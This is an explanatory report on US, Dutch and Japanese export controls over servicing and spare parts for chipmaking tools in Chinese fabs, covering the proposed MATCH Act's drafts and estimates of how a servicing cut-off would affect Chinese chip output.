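# Restrictions on servicing and spare parts for chipmaking tools in Chinese fabs

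## What do toolmakers still do for machines in Chinese fabs, and what is already barred?

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Throughout their working lives, its machines need parts, software and visiting engineers from the toolmakers that supplied them. Chinese fabs have bought machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. McGuire's *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), the congressional testimony of a former White House official who favours tighter controls, puts these five firms' combined share of the world market at 80 to 85 per cent. Since October 2022, US rules have barred American companies from helping the most advanced Chinese fabs. Dutch and Japanese companies have kept much more freedom to do so, but the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in December 2026, would narrow the difference.

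Servicing means any help, given on site or remotely, that keeps an installed machine working or improves it. It includes installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and advice on the process. The law often treats spare parts separately, because sending one abroad is an export of goods. A government can therefore allow a part to be shipped but forbid an engineer to fit it, or the reverse.

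### How the machines make a chip

Fabs build chips layer by layer. A deposition tool coats the wafer with a thin film. A lithography machine, or scanner, projects a circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on top, and an etching tool then removes the film wherever the developed pattern leaves it bare. Inspection tools measure the result, and the fab repeats the process for the next layer.

The finest patterns come from extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. The most advanced type that Chinese fabs have been able to buy is the immersion DUV scanner, which uses deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and sharpens the image with a film of water between lens and wafer. ASML's NXT:1980i, the commonest model in China, can print features down to about 38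 nanometres in one exposure. That is too coarse for the densest layers of a 7-nanometre-class chip. (The "7" names a generation of technology; no part of the chip need measure 7 nanometres.)

Fabs get around the limit by patterning the same layer more than once. They split a dense pattern into two or more sparse ones, each with gaps wide enough to print, and place the second set of lines in the gaps of the first. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that a 7-nanometre logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures where an EUV machine would need one. A Chinese fab therefore spends one and a half to two times as many scanner hours on each wafer as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC does with EUV. This is expensive, but SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was selling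 7-nanometre chips made this way in 2022.

With this method, if the second exposure is a few nanometres off, lines merge or miss their contacts and the chip fails. Two NXT:1980i scanners in good condition can match their patterns to within 2.5 nanometres, but they need maintenance to stay that accurate.

### What wears out, and who puts it right

The laser that lights a scanner uses up its gas and electrodes as it fires. Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in California, makes light sources for these machines, so the Dutch scanner has an American component, which matters for the legal rules discussed later. Lenses age under ultraviolet light. *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes set replacement intervals for parts of the light source, the lens and the stage that carries the wafer. The machines also need regular recalibration, and their software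 must be updated whenever the fab changes its process. Conditions are harsher in etching and deposition tools, where plasma erodes the chamber lining and the electrostatic chuck, the plate that holds the wafer flat by electric charge. Fabs replace or refurbish both on a schedule.

A fab's own technicians do much of the daily upkeep. But Huxiu reports that Chinese fabs still rely heavily on the original toolmaker to calibrate core modules, trace deep faults and repair components. The American Enterprise Institute says immersion scanners undergo specialised maintenance about every six months, often with ASML staff on site. Equipment exporters also typically keep staff at the customer's plant to help operate the machines, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department office that writes US export rules.

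By late 2023, ASML had more than 1,600 employees in mainland China, up from about 500 in early 2018, along with 12 warehouses and logistics centres and a repair centre, according to TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023), an interview with the company's China president, Shen Bo. Data Center Dynamics' *ASML plans new reuse and repair center in Beijing* reports that ASML has since planned an upgraded repair centre in Beijing, which the company said would replace the old one. Shen said staff take customers' calls at two or three in the morning because every minute of downtime costs the fab money. He said they also help customers get the most out of working equipment and tune their process. This second kind of help is more sensitive for export control, because an engineer who comes to fix a scanner may also raise the fab's yield of good chips.

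Chinese fabs depend on toolmakers partly for information. In *Lithography War* (2026), @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous writer who claims 30 years' experience as a lithography engineer, says that the scanners generate machine data which even the fabs running them cannot see. If that is right, ASML can diagnose faults from readings that its customers lack. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, says in *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026) that outside repairers may struggle to replace the proprietary software and process settings of other high-end tools. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* product page advertises worldwide uptime above 97 per cent for one version of the scanner, a figure that fabs reach with ASML's support.

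### How many machines are in China

The most quoted figure for the installed base, the machines already delivered to Chinese fabs, is 343 immersion scanners. It comes from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a group that wants to end all immersion exports to China. According to WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026), a German news report on the analysis, the total covers deliveries from 2012 to early 2026, and nobody outside the fabs knows how many of the machines still run. ASML supplied all 343. Huxiu breaks the total down into about 270 of the NXT:1980i, 28 newer models and about 45 of the NXT:1970i and older. The headline of Shilov (2026), *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, also mentions "270 ASML scanners", which could be misread to mean that other makers supplied the remaining 73.

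So the 270 scanners are all one model. The 28 newer scanners are at least as capable, which brings the number that could make 7-nanometre chips to nearly 300. The number that actually do so may be lower, because fabs also use these machines for older generations of chip. The total also excludes immersion scanners made by the Japanese company Nikon. A supply-chain executive quoted in Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* said that most Chinese lines run on ASML or Nikon machines. @lithos_graphein writes of some 350 scanners "in operation", but seems to have rounded up the CTS total and assumed that every delivered machine is working.

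Many of these scanners are new. CTS estimates that Chinese firms bought about 90 of the NXT:1980i in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than €11.6 billion in total, though this cannot be checked against ASML's published accounts. The American Enterprise Institute also estimates about 90 immersion scanners for 2024, by multiplying the 129 that ASML shipped worldwide by Chinese buyers' 70 per cent share of sales. McGuire puts purchases in 2021 and 2022 at only 15 to 20 a year. If the CTS estimates are roughly right, more than half the fleet arrived in 2024 and 2025, and most of its servicing is still to come.

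The much larger figure of 1,400 comes from Shen's interview with TMTPost. He said that by the end of 2023 ASML would have installed "nearly 1,400 lithography and metrology machines" in China, where it made its first delivery in 1988. His number includes measuring equipment and scanners of every age, and it is now three years old. A claim from the same month that ASML would install 600 DUV machines in China by 2025 was a mistranslation. ASML told Tom's Hardware that 600 was its target for yearly worldwide capacity (*ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025*, 2023).

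### The American rules

Controls on scanners have mostly restricted sales and left the machines already in China running, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. The United States is the exception, because it has also targeted servicing.

The US government put SMIC on the Entity List, its register of restricted foreign buyers, in 2020. On 7 October 2022 it extended restrictions from individual companies to a whole class of factories. It did so by amending the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which determine which goods, software and technology need an export licence. The amendment set thresholds for what are now called advanced-node chips: logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM (working memory) with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, and NAND (storage memory) with 128 or more layers. McGuire gives the NAND threshold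 as 144 layers, but it is 128 in the regulation.

Export controls usually apply to goods, but the US persons rule, part of the October 2022 package, applies to people and companies. American citizens, permanent residents and companies need a licence to ship an item to an advanced-node fab in China, help someone else ship it, or service it, if they know the fab will use it to develop or produce chips. They need the licence even if the item has no American content. The Commerce Department announced a presumption of denial for applications involving Chinese-owned fabs.

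American toolmakers began pulling their engineers out within days. The rule led all US companies to halt on-site and remote maintenance at the advanced fabs, according to McGuire. ASML, which employs many Americans, told its US staff to stop supporting customers in China while it studied the rule.

The US persons rule grew out of an old power to stop citizens from assisting weapons programmes. Allied governments have similar powers, but none had told its own nationals that work on advanced chips in China could count as such assistance, as one commenter on the rule pointed out in a submission summarised by the Bureau of Industry and Security. A Dutch engineer could therefore stay at a fab that an American colleague had to leave.

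In October 2023, the Bureau revised the package and eased the US persons rule so that individual Americans could keep working for companies headquartered in the United States or closely allied countries. The change helped American employees of ASML and Tokyo Electron but did little for Lam Research or KLA, because each company is itself a US person.

The same revision tightened the de minimis threshold, the share of controlled US content above which a foreign-made product falls under US export law. The threshold for China is usually 25 per cent, but the Bureau cut it to zero for one class of immersion scanner bound for advanced-node production, so a single American component was enough to bring such a scanner under US law. The South China Morning Post reported that this covered the NXT:1980Di, which Dutch rules did not then restrict. The zero threshold did not apply if the exporting country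 had put the machine on its own control list, which gave the Dutch government a reason to impose its own controls.

In December 2024 the Commerce Department issued two foreign direct product rules, which extend US export law to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. It had found that overseas subsidiaries of American and allied firms were still selling equipment to restricted Chinese fabs. One rule covers the types of tool that the United States controls for all of China, and the other covers nearly any tool going to a named group of advanced fabs. A foreign machine falls under the rules if it contains any US content or any part made with US technology. Even a single chip made on American equipment is enough. Since every modern tool has such a chip, McGuire considers the rules almost impossible to design around.

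The rules exempt 33 countries, however, including the Netherlands and Japan. They apply to tools shipped from countries outside the exemption, such as Singapore and Malaysia, where American toolmakers have factories. The December package also restricted software that could unlock DUV scanners for repeated patterning, the American Enterprise Institute notes, though Chinese engineers have reportedly kept writing their own.

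In April 2026 the Department acted faster by sending "is-informed" letters, which impose a licence requirement on the recipient without a new regulation, to several companies including Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA. The letters stopped shipments of tools and materials to two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026), which summarises reporting by Reuters. One of the plants, Fab 6 in Shanghai, officially makes 28- and 22-nanometre chips, which are well outside the US thresholds. Reuters' sources said that a Hua Hong affiliate was developing a 7-nanometre process there and aimed to make several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. The other plant, Fab 8a, was apparently still under construction. The case shows a weakness in rules that depend on what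 a supplier knows about a fab, because an American company could take the plant's published description at face value until the letters arrived. Hua Hong may still be able to buy replacements from non-US suppliers, including Chinese ones.

### The Dutch and Japanese rules

The Netherlands began to require licences for the NXT:2000i and newer immersion scanners in September 2023. On 7 September 2024 it added the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, and ASML has since applied to The Hague instead of Washington for licences for these two models. ASML can still sell controlled scanners to China with a licence, and if CTS's figure for 2025 is right, it delivered 89 NXT:1980i scanners there that year, the first full year of Dutch controls on the model. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes sales of advanced DUV scanners as banned to specific Chinese chipmakers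 but otherwise allowed in China.

The Netherlands has no general ban on servicing, and McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that allied firms still kept staff on site at advanced fabs, including those of SMIC and Huawei. He found that allied parts were also largely unrestricted, except for components specially designed for tools whose export to anywhere in China an ally controls. On that reading, a lens module for a scanner that needs an export licence also needs permission, but a general-purpose pump does not. The Dutch control list also covers software specially designed for the use of the listed machines, so a software update can need its own licence. There is little public evidence on how the Dutch government decides such requests. An American-made part, such as a laser module from Cymer's Californian plant, remains subject to US law wherever ASML ships it from.

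Since July 2023, Japan has required licences to export 23 categories of lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection equipment. TrendForce notes that the rules formally apply to every destination. Japan has no counterpart to the US persons rule either. Both allies also let their companies sell less advanced tools to fabs that can buy nothing from an American supplier.

For an advanced SMIC fab, the rules in force in early December 2026 work out like this:

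| Toolmaker | Sell a tool? | Ship a part? | Send an engineer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA) | No, without a US licence that officials presume to deny | No, on the same terms | No, on site or remotely |
| Dutch (ASML) | EUV no; immersion scanners only with a Dutch licence, which an advanced fab is unlikely to get; less advanced tools yes | Mostly yes; a Dutch licence for parts specially designed for controlled tools, a US licence for American-made parts | Yes |
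| Japanese (Tokyo Electron, Nikon) | Only with a Japanese licence in the 23 categories; other tools yes | Mostly yes, with similar exceptions | Yes |

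## What would the proposed restrictions change, and why were they proposed?

Supporters of tighter rules point to a chip that a ban on new sales could not have stopped, because SMIC made it with machines it already owned. In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a smartphone with a new processor called the Kirin 9000S. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found that SMIC had made the chip on a 7-nanometre process. Washington had cut Huawei off from TSMC three years earlier, and Huawei had now found a domestic replacement. Bloomberg later reported that SMIC had used ASML scanners, along with Applied Materials and Lam Research tools bought before October 2022.

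SMIC has since made Ascend processors, Huawei's AI chips, on 7-nanometre lines. They are weaker evidence than the Kirin of what Chinese fabs can do, because TechInsights also found TSMC-made silicon in some of them, which Huawei had obtained through an intermediary. But the Kirin does not show how much SMIC needs foreign engineers. American toolmakers had withdrawn theirs ten months before the phone went on sale, so SMIC either managed without foreign engineers or got enough help from the Dutch and Japanese firms that still supported it.

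### The gap between American and allied toolmakers

In October 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP published *Selling the Forges of the Future*, which drew on sales figures it had requested from the five big toolmakers. The committee found that Chinese customers had bought $38 billion of equipment from them in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022, when the main American controls began. China accounted for about 39 per cent of the five companies' combined sales. The purchases were legal and included tools for older kinds of chip, so the total does not measure how much the sales helped advanced fabs. The committee also found that non-American toolmakers were selling to Chinese companies that their American competitors could not supply. It recommended controls on whole countries instead of listed companies, and restrictions on components that Chinese firms could use to build their own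 tools.

Servicing widens the same gap. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, says one motive for the bill is fairness, because American companies gave up this business on the assumption that the allies would follow, and the allies did so only in part. Congress also lost patience with the executive branch. According to ChinaTalk, the government has made no substantial change to its rules on chips and chipmaking tools since December 2024, and the Trump administration has considered loosening some controls. The April 2026 letters about Hua Hong were a narrower step.

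The ban CTS wants on exports of immersion machines would stop the fleet from growing but leave the delivered machines in use. A limit on servicing and parts would also affect those machines. The House Select Committee on China has since backed the MATCH Act, which would ban the exports and limit servicing and parts. The committee's second report on the subject, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, recommends passing the bill, according to its *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*.

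### How the MATCH Act would work

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, led the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The original cosponsors included Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats.

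The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), in a draft dated 27 March, would give the Netherlands, Japan and any other allied country that makes critical tools a fixed time to match American controls. If they did not, it would extend US law to their exports.

Within 60 days of enactment, officials from the Commerce and State Departments, working with Defense and Energy, must list the tools the bill covers. They must base the list on whether any "country of concern", a group that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, makes a comparable tool in high volume. Every immersion DUV scanner goes on the list automatically, however accurately it aligns one layer with the next, so the bill would cover the older scanners as well as the NXT:1980i. Several kinds of etching and deposition equipment are also listed automatically.

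The officials must also list Chinese fabs that make advanced-node chips, as US regulations define them. Plants belonging to SMIC, the memory-makers CXMT and YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or any Chinese toolmaker must be listed whatever they make. The draft also covers plants belonging to these companies' subsidiaries, affiliates and joint-venture partners, and plants that any of these companies used to own.

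Meanwhile, American diplomats must press the allies to adopt two sets of controls. One covers sales of the listed tools anywhere in China. The other covers shipments of almost any item to a listed fab and servicing of equipment inside it.

On day 150 the officials must either certify to Congress that every allied supplier country has put the controls in place or name the countries that have not. They can postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if they certify that an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls. They must also report what they have done to stop Chinese fabs stockpiling tools during the delay.

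If any country fails the test, the US government must issue regulations that bring its exports under American law. The draft applies them to any item that "is or can be made" subject to the EAR, including foreign products that contain any amount of controlled American content, or a chip presumed to be made with American technology or equipment. Like the 2024 rules, they would cover practically every modern tool, but the exemption for allies would no longer protect a country that had missed the deadline.

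An ally can later escape the American regulations by adopting its own controls, but the United States must restore the regulations within 60 days if it finds that the ally has materially weakened those controls. ChinaTalk describes the bill as carving export controls into stone, because no president could undo them alone. The House drafts, however, would expire five years after enactment.

### What changed between March and June

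Baumgartner softened the text within weeks. The version he offered to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 20 April had the longer deadline and the looser rule on servicing (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). He kept both in June, when he proposed adding the bill to the House's annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

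| | March draft | June amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Officials list tools and fabs | Day 60 | Day 90, after consulting allies |
| Deadline for allies | Day 150, or day 240 with a waiver | Day 240, or day 300 with a waiver |
| Servicing at a listed fab | Licence needed, with a policy of denial | Licence needed, with no clear policy |
| Goods sent to a listed fab from a country that missed the deadline | Prohibited | Prohibited |
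| Fabs listed whatever they make | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, Chinese toolmakers, and their affiliates and partners | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC where US controls already applied on 1 January 2026; Chinese toolmakers |
| Existing foreign-owned fabs that make advanced-node chips | Exempt | Exempt |

The change on servicing matters most. Under a policy of denial, officials normally refuse applications, so the licence requirement is effectively a ban. A presumption of denial leaves applicants some room to argue for an exception. The June amendment sets a presumption of denial for goods but only requires a licence for servicing, so the Commerce Department could approve or refuse servicing applications as it saw fit.

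One clause makes this less clear by requiring the department to certify later to Congress that it and the allies review servicing applications "under the same standard". This could mean the standard for goods, set out in the preceding clause, in which case servicing would also face a presumption of denial. It could also mean that the US and Dutch governments must treat applications alike. The second reading fits better because the amendment elsewhere sets out the two kinds of licence separately and attaches the presumption only to goods, but a strict administration could still adopt the first.

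The narrower definition of a fab would affect Hua Hong. The March draft covers all its plants by name, but under the June amendment a Hua Hong plant counts only if it is "engaged in the production" of advanced-node chips. Fab 6 might therefore stay off the list until its reported 7-nanometre process reached production. The same test would apply to plants that work for Huawei but don't belong to a listed company.

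Both drafts exempt an existing fab that makes advanced-node chips if a company based outside the countries of concern owns and runs it. Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an and SK Hynix's in Wuxi are the obvious beneficiaries. The exemption does not cover new plants, and a fab loses it if a Chinese company takes over.

Both drafts treated spare parts more strictly than servicing. If the Netherlands missed the deadline, either draft would prohibit shipping any applicable item from there to a listed fab. That wording appears to cover replacement lasers for ASML scanners, since a laser is an item and the June amendment even gives deep ultraviolet light sources as an example of a component that officials should consider for the list of critical equipment. ChinaTalk, however, finds the language too vague to show whether Cymer and its Japanese competitor Gigaphoton could still send these lasers. ChinaTalk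 is more convincing on enforcement, which it expects an administration to keep to the minimum.

### A Dutch engineer at SMIC

Suppose ASML sends a Dutch engineer to an advanced SMIC fab to update the software on an immersion scanner, and the president signs the bill on 31 December 2026. Today the engineer is allowed to go, though the software may need a Dutch export licence.

Under the March draft, the visit could continue until 30 May 2027, or until 28 August with the waiver. By then, either the Netherlands or, in its place, the United States would have imposed a licence requirement. ASML would have to apply to whichever government had imposed it, and either would refuse. Remote servicing from the Netherlands would also need a licence, because the definition of servicing covers remote work and explicitly includes software and firmware updates.

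Under the June amendment, the engineer could carry on until 28 August 2027, or 27 October with the waiver. After that ASML would need a licence, which officials might grant. They could, for instance, allow an update that kept the scanner safe to run and refuse one that made it print more accurately.

Export law treats a software update as an item, like a laser or a lens. If the Netherlands had not adopted matching controls, the amendment would prohibit sending items to the fab, so an engineer might hold a licence to install an update that ASML could not lawfully supply. The Commerce Department's later regulations would have to settle whether an update counts as servicing, an export or both.

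### A route that needs no new law

A Dutch engineer's work is not an item under the EAR, and the engineer is not American, so the US government needs another legal basis for controlling that work. The April and June texts point to General Prohibition 10, which is already part of the EAR.

This rule forbids anyone, of any nationality, to sell, move, store, use, finance or "otherwise service" an item subject to the EAR while knowing that someone has violated the regulations, or is about to, in connection with that item. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that a violation has occurred or will occur, so a company cannot avoid liability by choosing not to ask.

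The Commerce Department has used the rule this way before. In March 2022 it published a list of about 100 aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia in breach of US controls, and warned that anyone who refuelled or repaired them in any country risked penalties. In May 2025 it issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break the same rule, because their makers had probably violated US controls in producing them.

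To apply the rule to SMIC, the department could tell ASML that SMIC had used particular scanners to make chips for Huawei without the required US licence. ASML could no longer claim it didn't know, and its engineers would risk breaking US law each time they serviced those machines. The government could do this without a vote in Congress or a 150-day wait.

The argument has weaknesses, though. The scanner must fall under the EAR, and a machine that ASML shipped lawfully from the Netherlands under the exemption may not. The department would also have to show that the violation occurred "in connection with" the scanner. An unlicensed chip for Huawei is plainly involved in a violation, but it is less clear that the machine that printed it is. By contrast, the aircraft that needed repair had themselves crossed the border illegally. Congress could remove much of this doubt by directing the department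 to apply the rule to servicing, as the April and June texts do. Without such a law, a later administration could withdraw the guidance as easily as this one issued it.

### Where the bill stands

As of 4 December 2026, the MATCH Act is not law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved a version, but the Act's supporters now hope to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

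In July, Senate leaders put the proposed restrictions into a package of amendments to their chamber's defence bill, along with two bills on AI chips, according to a news item reposted by Senator Jim Banks (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Democrats had just blocked debate on the defence bill over its cost and the war with Iran. In August, conservative groups wrote to House leaders asking them to keep the three measures in the final version (Chalfant, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed its own defence bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

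Tim Scott's support was important because he chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. He signalled that support for the first time on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that refers to "a slate of bills", but the quoted lines do not name the MATCH Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a Pakistani technology site, names the Act as one of the three bills and describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Citing Bloomberg, the article adds that the leaders of both chambers expected to release the combined defence bill within days.

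Faisal also reports that negotiators softened the servicing rule from an outright ban to a requirement that ASML get US permission to service restricted tools in China. The allies would have 150 days to align their controls. These terms combine the March deadline with the June approach to servicing, and match neither House draft. ChinaTalk also gives 150 days, but it calls the House and Senate versions identical in substance, even though the House text had changed to 240 days in April. Until Congress publishes the combined bill, 150 days is the best-reported figure but remains unconfirmed. A 240-day deadline would give Chinese fabs three more months to stock up on parts.

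Both chambers must still pass the combined bill, and the president must sign it. If the reported terms stay in the bill and he signs it on 31 December, the Dutch engineer would need permission starting around the end of May 2027.

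## Would Chinese fabs lose output without foreign servicing?

If ASML's engineers stopped visiting SMIC, the scanners there would keep printing at first. Output would fall later, as machines stood idle for longer and more of their chips turned out faulty. A formula separates the two effects:

*good wafers = scanners × uptime × exposures per hour ÷ exposures per wafer × yield*

Uptime is the share of time a scanner is available to print, and yield is the share of chips that work. A "good wafer" here means a wafer's worth of working chips.

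### A worked example

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) says the relevant scanners are rated at 275 to 330 wafers an hour. A wafer needs about 100 exposures if a dozen of a 7-nanometre chip's roughly 80 lithography steps take three exposures each and the rest take one. The other inputs are less certain, so the example is only illustrative.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners | 270 | CTS estimate of NXT:1980i deliveries, not all necessarily running |
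| Uptime | 90 per cent, falling to 70 | Assumption |
| Exposures per hour | 275 | Bottom of the rated range |
| Exposures per wafer | 100 | Rough calculation from AEI's layer counts |
| Yield | 50 per cent | Assumption |

In a year of 8,760 hours, this fleet would make 2.9 million good wafers at 90 per cent uptime and 2.3 million at 70 per cent, a fall of 22 per cent. These totals are far higher than real production because they assume that every scanner runs at its rated speed and makes only 7-nanometre chips. The 22 per cent fall is more reliable because it depends only on the two uptime figures. If yield also dropped from 50 to 40 per cent, output would be 1.8 million good wafers, 38 per cent below the original 2.9 million.

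Even a fall of that size might not reduce Huawei's output of AI chips. AEI reports that Huawei wants 1.6 million logic dies, the individual chips cut from a wafer, in 2026. If a wafer holds 80 dies and half of them work, Huawei needs 40,000 wafers, or 4 million exposures. Three scanners could manage that at 70 per cent uptime. If the scanners ran at a quarter of their rated speed and only 20 per cent of the dies worked, Huawei would still need only about two dozen of the 270. The Chinese government could reserve the best parts and engineers for those machines and let output of phone chips, memory and older products fall instead. A cut-off would therefore be less of a threat to the 2026 target than to China's plans to expand well beyond it, unless alignment deteriorated on the reserved scanners too.

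### Fast and slow effects

Some faults stop a machine completely. A scanner with a dead laser cannot print, and an etching tool with a cracked chuck cannot hold a wafer. Lost calibration also does harm quickly, because it spoils the alignment of each layer with the ones beneath it, known as overlay. A scanner whose overlay has drifted may keep running but produce scrap, so uptime alone would understate the damage.

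The scanners need maintenance every six months, which suggests roughly when trouble would start. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) similarly estimated in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, an analysis from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, that existing fabs would be "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months" if Washington required a licence to sell or service any tool with American content. They assumed that American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers would all stop selling and servicing every kind of tool at the same time. The estimate also dates from October 2024, before Chinese fabs received another year's worth of scanners and spares.

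Other losses would build up over years, because without upgrades and process advice a fab would find it harder to raise yields or move to a finer process. ASML can still maintain its scanners in China, but it is already barred from improving their overlay or raising their throughput by more than one per cent, according to Fudzilla, a technology news site citing the Financial Times.

### What happened to fabs that lost American support

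The memory-maker YMTC had prepared for a cut-off. It began removing American technology from its production lines in 2019, when no significant US controls applied to it, and more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The October 2022 rules still hit YMTC hard. In mid-2024 Lam Research's finance chief, Douglas Bettinger, told investors that a Chinese NAND customer, perhaps the company's largest, had been strong in 2022 and "went away in '23". Bettinger did not name YMTC, but the description fits. Lam was still selling almost nothing to domestic Chinese NAND plants then. In late 2024 CSIS judged that export controls had reversed China's progress in NAND, but it left open how long the setback would last.

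YMTC evidently survived, since CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes it as one of China's two dominant memory producers. Lam's sales do not show when YMTC recovered, because they record its purchases from one supplier, not its wafer output. YMTC also lost new machines and servicing at the same time, so its troubles do not show the effect of losing servicing alone.

SMIC fared better, continuing production and development after American support stopped. Since making the Kirin 9000S, it has moved to a more advanced process, N+3, which it uses for Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

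The withdrawal had gaps, though. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings joined by an automated overhead track that carries wafers. US regulators restricted one building as an advanced fab but treated the other as a plant for older chips, so it could keep importing American tools. In 2024, Lam could also legally supply an advanced fab from its Malaysian factory, provided that no American took part in making, selling, installing or servicing the tool.

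The two companies also depended on different machines. Advanced NAND has many stacked layers with deep holes etched through them, and Patel and colleagues say only Lam and Tokyo Electron make the low-temperature etching tools that the newest kinds need. YMTC therefore lost one of two possible suppliers for its hardest step. SMIC's hardest step is lithography, and its Dutch supplier, ASML, stayed. SMIC's record is therefore good evidence that a Chinese fab can manage without American engineers, but much weaker evidence that it could manage without Dutch ones.

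### Ways round a cut-off

Chinese fabs have been stockpiling equipment and spare parts for years. CSIS reports that in July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, said their Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought early. Stockpiling works best for parts that wear out at a predictable rate, such as chamber linings, chucks and laser electrodes. It works less well for expensive modules that seldom fail, because a fab would have to buy one of each without knowing which it would need. Stockpiling parts also doesn't help a fab recalibrate a scanner.

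**Scavenging** could supply some of the missing parts, and the Chinese fleet suits it because 270 of the scanners are the same model. Suppose their owners stripped 27 for parts and so kept the other 243 at 90 per cent uptime. They would have the equivalent of 219 scanners running continuously, compared with 189 if they kept all 270 at 70 per cent. On these assumptions, they could strip up to 60 scanners before they were worse off. But the parts that fail first in a working scanner are often worn in the donor too, and the scanners belong to rival companies that might not want to share parts.

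Fabs could also hire the people who now service their machines. ASML's Chinese workforce is an obvious place to recruit, and toolmakers have long trained their customers' own technicians. Experienced staff should be able to keep most etching, deposition and cleaning tools running if they can get parts. Former ASML employees have already helped with the harder job of building China's EUV prototype, which sources in the programme said would have been "nearly impossible" without them, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

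Skill alone is not always enough to service a scanner, because some of the diagnostic data and software belong to ASML. TrendForce (2025) relayed an unconfirmed story from the American magazine The National Interest that Chinese engineers damaged an ASML scanner while taking it apart to study it and had to ask ASML for help.

Independent repairers already do more than routine upkeep. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation, says these repairers have fitted second-hand wafer stages, sensors, control systems and optical elements to scanners at SMIC and other fabs. Some of the parts came from machines dismantled abroad. Overlay is the main difficulty, because a new stage changes how the scanner vibrates and heats up, and the engineers have to realign it. They did this work while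 ASML was still providing basic maintenance, so it does not show that they could replace ASML altogether. Their supply of second-hand parts also depends on foreign sellers, whom a tighter law might deter.

Chinese-made parts are most promising for etching and deposition. The Chinese toolmakers Naura and AMEC build their own etching tools, which need chucks and chamber linings. They could plausibly make versions to fit a Lam machine, although a poor copy would lower the fab's yield. Sales of complete tools roughly indicate where Chinese engineering is strong. Tom's Hardware, citing China's semiconductor industry association, reports that domestic firms supplied more than 40 per cent of Chinese fabs' etching and deposition equipment in 2025 and 25 per cent of their measuring equipment. They supplied 18 per cent of the lithography equipment, mostly tools for older chips and for packaging.

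Optics and light sources are the hardest parts to replace. ASML's lenses come from the German company Zeiss and many of its lasers from Cymer. According to AI Futures Project, Zeiss makes the most advanced optics in a unit that works exclusively with ASML and in which ASML owns a 24.9 per cent stake. Chinese repairers can move a lens from one scanner to another, but they cannot yet order a new one of the same quality from a Chinese factory. Even the makers of China's own immersion scanner import many of its critical components from Japan. Chinese fabs could keep their scanners running on stored and salvaged optics for some time, perhaps years, but the number of working scanners would fall as those optics ran out.

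### Would a cut-off speed up Chinese substitutes?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times that cites Reuters. ASML has a commercial reason to say so, but some critics with no stated stake in its sales agree. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), a Dutch news report by IO+, says these critics expect Chinese chipmakers to take apart, modify and copy the scanners they already own.

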